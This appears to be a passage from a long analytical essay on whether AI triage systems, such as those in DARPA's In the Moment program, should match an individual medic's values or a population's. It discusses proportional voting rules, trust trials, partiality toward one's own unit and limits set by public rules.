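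Suppose ten similar casualties arrive one after another, and seven medics would evacuate them all while three would keep them all. The seven pay for the first two decisions. By then the three have saved 0.86 units between them, so they can afford the third decision before the seven can. They also win the sixth and either the ninth or the tenth, for a total of three out of ten. More generally, if 30 percent of the members always have an option they all accept, then in at least 30 percent of decisions at least one of them will approve of the result, though it may not be the same member each time.

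Proportional approval voting instead scores whole sequences of decisions and picks the one with the highest score. A member's first approved decision adds 1 to a sequence's score, her second adds 1/2, her third adds 1/3, and so on, so pleasing someone who rarely gets her way adds more. Chandak and colleagues prove that this rule never picks a sequence if another would give some members more approved decisions and nobody fewer. Phragmén's rule can pick such a sequence because it decides each case without using information about later ones. Proportional approval voting requires all the cases in advance, so it is better suited to writing guidelines for a list of scenarios than to live triage.

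Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted separate models for 197 countries and one combined model to 100 answers from each country. The models then made 100 decisions, each with 100 options drawn from those the countries ranked most differently. Each country's model approved its favourite option. Utility measures how well the decisions suited a country, and the Gini index measures inequality between countries.

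| Method | Average utility | Utility of the country a quarter of the way up from the bottom | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional approval voting | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Phragmén's rule | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Approval voting, where the most approvals win each round | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The combined model made the same decision as approval voting in 87 percent of rounds, compared with 61 to 76 percent for the five proportional rules tested. Training one model on equal numbers of answers from every country therefore produced something close to a vote in which the largest bloc wins, rather than giving the countries proportional influence.

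However, the proportional rules helped the worse-off countries only slightly, and lowered average utility by more than that. When the options were random instead of selected for disagreement, the proportional rules, approval voting and the combined model performed almost identically.

The result was stronger on real ballots from 41 voting districts of Shasta County, California, where Chandak and colleagues compared proportional approval voting with choosing the most popular option on each issue. When voters were ranked by how often they got their way, the voter a quarter of the way up from the bottom did so on 34 percent of issues under proportional approval voting, compared with 25 percent under the other method. The average across all voters fell only from 60 to 58 percent, perhaps because the majority gave up some close votes, where nearly as many voters gained as lost.

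Proportional rules share decisions among the voters, which makes sense when the voters live with the results, but in triage the casualties live with them. The third of ten similar casualties stays behind because of his place in the queue, much as a woman's access to abortion depends on her year of birth under the law Dworkin imagined. A designer could reduce this unfairness by applying the rule to kinds of wound instead of individual patients, so that the minority decides how the team treats some kinds and the majority decides the rest.

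Splitting up the steps of a single treatment is worse. Suppose there are two turns of care available, and two medics each want to give both turns to a different patient. Phragmén's rule gives each medic one turn, and both patients die. The models could avoid this if they had learned to change their votes once a patient has had a turn. Peters sees a similar risk in letting several language models vote on each fragment of a text, because the others could overrule a model in the middle of its sentence.

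Members can also gain by misreporting. A medic who hides her support for a decision that will pass anyway saves her voting money for a later one. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule can prevent manipulation entirely.

### The procedures compared

The table assumes that the models are accurate, that each medic's own policy is consistent, and that under a proportional rule each member approves only her favourite option.

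| Procedure | Decision that is nobody's first choice | Unanimity violation | Incoherence | Pattern that nobody holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each case | Possible with three or more options | Possible only across several cases | Possible | Possible |
| Random draw for each case | Ruled out | Possible only across several cases | Possible | Possible |
| One random draw for all cases | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
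| Most typical member | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Median of a single setting, odd number of members | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Medians of several settings | Possible | Possible | Possible if the settings constrain one another | Possible |
| Proportional rule | Ruled out | Possible only across several cases | Possible | Possible |

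## Whether to match one person or a population

A machine that copies one consistent medic will always make decisions that at least she endorses. But those decisions also affect patients and colleagues who may disagree with her, so a designer still has to decide whether copying one person's style is right. DARPA has changed its answer to this question since the In the Moment program began.

### From the spread of experts to one person

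The original plan, in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), took its standard from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so there is no single correct outline to check a computer's against. Researchers instead compare the computer's outlines with human experts' outlines, and count its performance as comparable to a human's if it falls within the experts' range over many trials. DARPA meant to judge triage algorithms similarly, by mapping their responses onto the distribution of trusted experts' attributes.

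The analogy has limits, because an outline halfway between two radiologists' outlines is probably reasonable, but a policy halfway between two medics' policies may treat people whom both would refuse to treat. A policy can also fall within the experts' range easily when they disagree widely. If some medics accept a 2 percent risk to a helicopter crew and others accept 18 percent, a limit of 15 percent is within the range even if the medic in charge finds it reckless.

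DARPA now describes the program as a study of whether alignment "to individual humans" affects willingness to delegate, although one of its stated goals still mentions groups. Other researchers use the term "decision-maker alignment", which *Decision-Maker Alignment* (2025) defines as how algorithms align with the values of individual decision makers. The standard has changed since 2022 from whether a machine resembles the experts as a group to whether a particular person would let it decide for her.

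The program's second phase began in April 2025. According to Kitware, it aims to delegate decisions with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody approves each one. A close match between the machine and the medic then matters more, because she will not be there to correct the machine's decisions.

### What the trust trials compared

Cohn and colleagues ran the program's first structured test of whether people trust a decision-maker more when it matches them. The 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics, answered probes on two attributes, volume of life and quality of life. They also saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without learning whether these were human, and rated their trust in each one and their willingness to delegate to it. The team had tuned the machines to between 14 and 16 different targets. How closely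 a machine matched a participant did not significantly predict trust on either attribute.

A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. Cohn and colleagues also found that the scenarios often left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. For the next study they added a standard injury-severity score for each casualty and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but for quality of life it did so only after the team rescored the answers using its calibration population. The rescoring may well be an improvement, but the team devised it after seeing which attribute had failed, so the quality-of-life result needs to be confirmed with new participants.

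McVay and colleagues tested new participants on different attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and their main analysis covers 64. Participants saw decisions from a baseline machine, one steered toward a target close to their own profile, and one steered toward a target far from it. When the targets covered several attributes, trust rose with alignment. The regression coefficient, or predicted change in trust per one-point change in alignment, was 0.289. The correlation was 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. For targets with a single attribute, the coefficient was 0.257 and the correlation was 0.22.

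When participants had to delegate to either the aligned machine or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. Kitware gives 85 percent as the goal for the second phase, up from 60 percent. This large majority is compatible with the weak correlation because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. It also leaves out the option of delegating to neither machine.

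Agreement seems to raise trust among laypeople too. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians without medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Participants who received no explanations trusted the AI somewhat less, but that difference could be due to chance. Explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI.

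The program's researchers have also published on the link between alignment and trust. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version of the work. The later journal article states its conclusion in its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

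None of the trials described here reports a comparison between a machine matched to the individual medic and one matched to the group's average. An unsteered baseline can't replace that comparison, because it reflects the habits of a language model, which may be far from those of any group of medics. Without the comparison, it is hard to tell how much trust comes from personal matching and how much from avoiding a bad mismatch.

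Suppose five medics have the attribute levels shown below. For each medic, one machine matches her level exactly, another uses the group average of 0.5, and a third copies the colleague whose level differs most from hers.

| Medic's level | Distance from matched machine | Distance from average machine | Distance from mismatched machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
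| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

If trust falls in proportion to distance, medics in a trial will trust matched machines more than mismatched ones by 0.64. Replacing the average machine with personal ones would raise trust by only 0.24, three eighths as much. The gain would be larger if the medics formed two opposed groups, because the average machine would then match neither.

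Trust is also weak evidence that a machine decides well. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people interacted with AI assistants prompted to hold particular opinions. Participants rated the assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. If agreement alone makes an assistant seem more competent, a medic may trust a machine that decides as she does whether or not it decides well.

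### What makes a target defensible

A target is defensible if the people responsible for the machine can justify its decisions to everyone with a stake in them, including the patients it treats last. The medic's trust in the machine is part of that justification, but a family asking why a soldier died will want more explanation than that.

The family will want someone to take responsibility for the decision and explain it. A medic whose profile the machine copies can say that she would have done the same, and why. But her explanation is accurate only if the machine chose for her reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied an AI advisor's recommendations and reasons separately in a study of 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. A questionnaire measured each participant's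 values. One advisor recommended the option those values favoured but gave other reasons. Another used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option. A third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

Participants chose to ask the advisor that shared only their reasons 40 percent of the time, more often than either of the others. When they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted by about 13 percentage points from that advisor toward the one that matched both. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12 percent for consultation to 38 percent for letting an advisor act on their behalf, perhaps because people welcome a challenge when they can still reject it. The study involved ordinary dilemmas and hypothetical tasks, but it suggests that McVay and colleagues' 85 percent would be lower if medics could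 keep the decision.

No medic can take responsibility for an averaged policy in the same way, but an institution can. A hospital can publish the averaged settings as its protocol and answer for the results, and doctors already follow many protocols they would have written differently. The hospital would need a better justification for the settings than that they are averages. A machine that reproduces the whole distribution of medics' decisions is harder to explain, because a family would learn that most of the medics would have evacuated their son but the machine's random draw decided against it.

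Matching a distribution also treats similar cases differently, as a random draw among medics does. Giving each medic a personal machine would preserve the inconsistency that already exists among medics, because similar casualties reach different medics. One fixed policy for everyone avoids this inconsistency, whether the policy comes from an average or from a single medic.

Researchers disagree about whether such differences are a fault. *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026) states the premise of research on "noise", that experts with the same training, qualifications and information should make similar decisions. In the Moment starts from the premise that equally competent medics may reasonably differ. Which premise fits a given difference depends on whether it is a lapse or something the medic would defend.

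Patients also have a claim to be consulted. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, which draws on interviews with staff and patients in Swedish primary care, notes that studies of trust in healthcare often overlook patients. In the interviews, fit with clinical expertise was one of several influences on trust, along with accurate information from patients and supervision of their safety. In a study of 34 Australian adults, reported by epocrates, participants named accountability and governance among their conditions for accepting AI in care, and generally saw it as an input to a clinician's judgment. In urgent cases, they put fast, potentially lifesaving treatment ahead of worries about data.

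A machine can match its medic perfectly and still fail this test. When *ALIGN* steered a language model toward moral desert, or treating people according to what they deserve, the model treated an injured thief second even though his injuries were worse. A medic who ranks patients by merit might trust the model because of that choice, but the thief could object that it is not a hospital's job to judge him.

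A designer who wants accuracy can combine the two targets by pooling the facts and leaving the values to the individual. The two doctors in the earlier example both want to operate but disagree about whether the patient is bleeding internally. If each doctor's personal machine used the pooled probability of 50 percent with that doctor's own values, both machines would score operating at −2 and wait. This would go against what both doctors want, but each doctor would also choose to wait if he or she accepted the pooled estimate.

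Greater accuracy can make up for imperfect alignment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when someone should delegate to an agent whose values differ from hers. Letting the agent decide every problem requires near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs. Delegating in one context can make sense with much less of both, if the agent is more accurate or has options she lacks.

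Suppose a medic misjudges the facts in 30 cases out of 100. A machine with the group's average values misjudges them in 10, and in 12 others makes a trade-off that she rejects. If she considers all these errors equally bad, she should prefer the machine's 22 errors to her own 30. This justifies delegating to this machine, but it does not make average values the better target, because an equally accurate machine with her own values would make only 10 errors by her standards.

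### Favouring one's own unit

Affiliation focus, the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit, brings these criteria into conflict. It was one of McVay and colleagues' four attributes, so some of the trust in their aligned machines may have arisen because the machines shared a medic's partiality. Cohn and colleagues similarly warn about quality of life, since a machine that copies a medic with a strong preference for patients who will function well afterwards may give low priority to people with severe disabilities.

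Averaging can spread such partiality as well as dilute it. Suppose three medics score each casualty's medical priority from 0 to 100 and add a bonus for members of their own unit. Medic A adds nothing, Medic B adds 5 and Medic C adds 25. A soldier from their unit scores 60 and an outsider scores 68. Medics A and B treat the outsider first, while Medic C treats the soldier first. The average bonus is 10, which raises the soldier to 70, so the averaged machine treats the soldier first, as only Medic C would. If each medic had a personal machine instead, Medic C's partiality would affect only her own patients.

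Averaging across units raises a further problem, because "my own unit" refers to different people depending on who is speaking. Suppose half of a panel comes from Unit 1 and half from Unit 2, and every medic gives a 10-point bonus to her own unit. If the designer records the bonus as "own unit", all the medics agree and the average is 10. If the designer records which casualties get the points, the result is different:

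| Casualty | Bonus from Unit 1's medics | Bonus from Unit 2's medics | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier from Unit 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Soldier from Unit 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Civilian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine is now impartial between the two units but favours both over civilians. The medics' biases towards their own units cancelled because both units had medics on the panel, but civilians had none. A population target therefore protects people from partiality only if the population includes someone who would favour them.

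The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic might still defend favoring her comrades by saying that soldiers fight better when they know their comrades will look after them, or that she owes her comrades more than she owes strangers. But a designer who copies a strong affiliation focus is copying a preference that conflicts with a public rule, not just a difference in style, even if the medic trusts the result.

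### The case for matching an individual

The simplest argument for matching one person is coherence. A consistent person has already worked out how her priorities fit together. A pooled policy needs a new way to reconcile priorities, and this may fail in any of the ways described in earlier sections.

A personal match also helps when the medic and the machine share the work. If a patient needs two turns of care and the medic has given the first, a machine with her policy will give the second. A machine with the group's policy might switch to another patient and waste the turn she gave. The advantage lasts only as long as her shift. If the machine switches to the policy of each new medic who comes on duty, it may abandon treatments halfway through.

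In 2022, DARPA's program manager, Matt Turek, argued against a single fixed policy for a different reason. He said "one-size-fits-all risk values" would not work because combat changes quickly and a commander's intent varies between scenarios. This is a good argument for adjustable settings, but not for preferring a medic's personal profile to the group's. A machine with averaged settings could also follow a commander's order to conserve blood before an expected attack.

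The argument from accountability depends on how much control the medic keeps. She can reasonably answer for the machine's proposals if she reviews them. But if the machine acts without her review, she has approved only its general similarity to her and may never see the decision that goes wrong. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that matching one person also raises accountability questions, since the results may diverge from medical standards.

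Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that some decisions should not be put to a vote. Their example is a smartphone whose owner considers nudity wrong and wants it to block nude images. Averaging the views of many users would violate the owner's autonomy. The principle comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed that each person should have the final say over certain matters.

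Unlike the phone, a triage machine makes decisions that mostly affect people other than its owner. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that a doctor's standing to shape a triage tool might come from her institutional role instead. That seems right, but the role also limits her authority. A hospital gives doctors discretion to treat patients well, and it can withdraw discretion they use for something else.

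Sen also proved that individual authority can conflict with unanimity. Suppose two medics share a single dose of a new drug, and each has a machine that matches her preferences perfectly and decides for her own patient. Medic A distrusts the drug and would rather nobody took it, but if someone must, she would choose her own patient, who is under constant observation. Medic B wants someone to take it, preferably Medic A's patient, who needs it most, and otherwise her own. Medic A's machine withholds the dose from her patient, and Medic B's machine then gives it to Medic B's patient. This outcome violates unanimity because both medics would have preferred to give the dose to Medic A's patient.

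The medics could avoid this by talking to each other, but machines that follow fixed profiles could do so only if their designer let them bargain. So matching individuals does not avoid aggregation when several people share drugs, blood or helicopters. Cohn and colleagues list alignment within teams as a subject for future research.

### The case for matching a population

The main argument for matching a population is legitimacy. A casualty did not choose the medic whose style will decide whether he is flown out, and she was on duty partly by chance. A rule that reflects many people's views gives no single person that power, and an institution can publish it before anyone is hurt. Publishing a medic's personal profile would be much more awkward, since it might reveal how strongly she weighs patients' moral responsibility or her own safety.

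Pooling alone does not make a rule legitimate, though. An average of medics' views still reflects only one profession, and the example of the two units shows how such a panel can neglect people outside it. Legitimacy also depends on who chose the panel and whether anyone can challenge the result. Pooling isn't necessary either, since a democratic government could legitimately authorize a protocol written by one expert.

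Pooling also reduces the effect of one person's lapses and odd habits on the policy. But a designer can get much of this benefit from a single medic by fitting a consistent rule to her answers.

Matching the distribution of medics' decisions can also be defended as fair, because it gives minority views some influence over what happens. As with proportional voting rules, though, this fairness is towards the people whose views are counted, here the medics rather than the casualties.

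### Objections to both targets

Baum and Slavkovik question whether pooling people's views can replace moral reasoning. They distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's judgments, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a single case. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a well-known war photograph of a naked child from a news article. Removing it protects children but suppresses a historical record. Keeping it has the opposite effects and also respects the public's access to a public-domain image.

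If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, removing the photograph gets one and keeping it gets two. If an option needs at least two to be permissible, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Someone has to choose among these rules, even if the system relies on a poll, because the poll's designers must still decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to record and weigh people's answers, and which aggregation rule to use.

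The point applies equally to matching an individual. Choosing one medic gives everyone else's values a weight of zero, and choosing which attributes describe her determines which of her reasons the machine can represent. Baum and Slavkovik ask designers to state their assumptions and leave the results open to challenge and revision, but do not conclude that designers should stop pooling views.

Copying people may also be the wrong approach if the public expects something different from a machine. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults to judge conduct in a runaway mine train scenario. Different participants judged a repairman, a repair robot, a robot programmed by company engineers, or the engineers who programmed it. The standards for the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly. When the description mentioned the engineers, participants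 reasoned in a markedly more deontological way, giving more weight to duties and prohibitions and less to overall results.

People's judgments changed when they were reminded that somebody had designed the behaviour in advance. On this evidence, they do not hold machines to different standards simply because they are machines. People may have some sympathy for a medic who saves her friend first in a panic, but they might have much less for an engineer who programmed the same preference months earlier. Chen and Xie did not test that case, and one scenario with members of the public cannot settle how people would judge triage. Still, both individual and population targets assume that a machine should decide the way its medics do, and this assumption needs a defence.

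A stricter public standard is not necessarily better. People may react to the word "programmed" without considering the consequences of a prohibition. If a rule against sacrificing anyone leads to several deaths in a mass-casualty event, its supporters owe the victims an explanation too. The finding gives designers a reason to ask the public about designed machines specifically, rather than infer the answer from opinions about medics.

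Some people object to any machine in this role. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray, who found that people prefer humans to make life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military, partly because machines lack minds. They also cite Candrian and Scherer, who found that this lack of a mind made people more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, since an AI has no interests of its own. Neither finding supports choosing an average over an individual, but both suggest that a better profile will not persuade everyone to accept the machine.

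A more radical doubt is about aggregation itself, whose most famous critic, according to Baum and Slavkovik, is the philosopher John Taurek. In 1977 Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each, and denied that we have a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. He reasoned that none of the five would lose more than the one would. A population average that favours saving the greatest number does not answer this argument, because it shows only how many people disagree with Taurek.

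A designer can accept that and still need a policy. Taurek's argument is about whether to add up patients' losses, and a panel of medics who all agreed with him could still vote on when to toss a coin. Members who lose a vote may accept the result as a compromise, even if they think the majority is wrong, because they had a fair hearing and the casualties cannot wait. That reasoning works less well for patients who had no say in the procedure.

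*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that human values define no unique, fixed target. Designers must choose what to align a system with, find out what people want, and keep up as those wants change. All three problems affect individuals as well as populations, since a medic's past choices are incomplete evidence of her values and a hard deployment may change those values. Some targets are still worse than others. Designers can rule out a machine that copies ethnic prejudice, for example, without knowing which alternative is best.

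### Individual styles within public limits

Cohn and colleagues favour a middle position, in which medical doctrine and ethical standards limit how far a machine may follow its user. Baum and Slavkovik's account of moral decisions suggests one way to build such a machine. They separate judging which options are permissible from choosing one of the permissible options. A public body could set the rules for the first step, and the medic's profile could guide the second.

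Medic C adds 25 points for members of her own unit. Suppose she has one casualty from her unit and one outsider, with independent medical scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Her bonus reverses the medical order whenever the outsider leads by less than 25 points, which happens in about 22 percent of such pairs. If the rules cap the bonus at 5 points, the figure falls to about 5 percent. If they allow affiliation only to break exact ties, which is the most the Geneva Convention's standard would suggest, it falls to practically zero.

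The cap does not apply to differences that the public body is willing to allow. Medic C's machine could still search for more casualties where a colleague's would stay with the ones it had. Two similar patients might then get different treatment, but only where the public body had decided in advance that either treatment was acceptable. Medic C would probably trust the capped machine a little less than an exact copy, but protecting outsiders justifies that loss of trust.

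This arrangement also requires less agreement. Medics who rank volume of life and quality of life differently may all accept that nobody should lose treatment because of a disability they already had. Medics, patients and lawyers could help write such limits without agreeing on a complete policy.

The limits still come from a group, so the problems of pooling can return. A panel might decide by majority that no flight may expose its crew to more than a 10 percent risk, and by a different majority that no casualty who needs surgery may stay at the field hospital. If the only flight carries a 12 percent risk, the two rules forbid every option. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that a machine could then choose the least objectionable option, ask a human or defer the decision. But if no human is supervising the machine, it may have no one to ask, and deferring keeps the casualty at the field hospital.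 The panel therefore has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.
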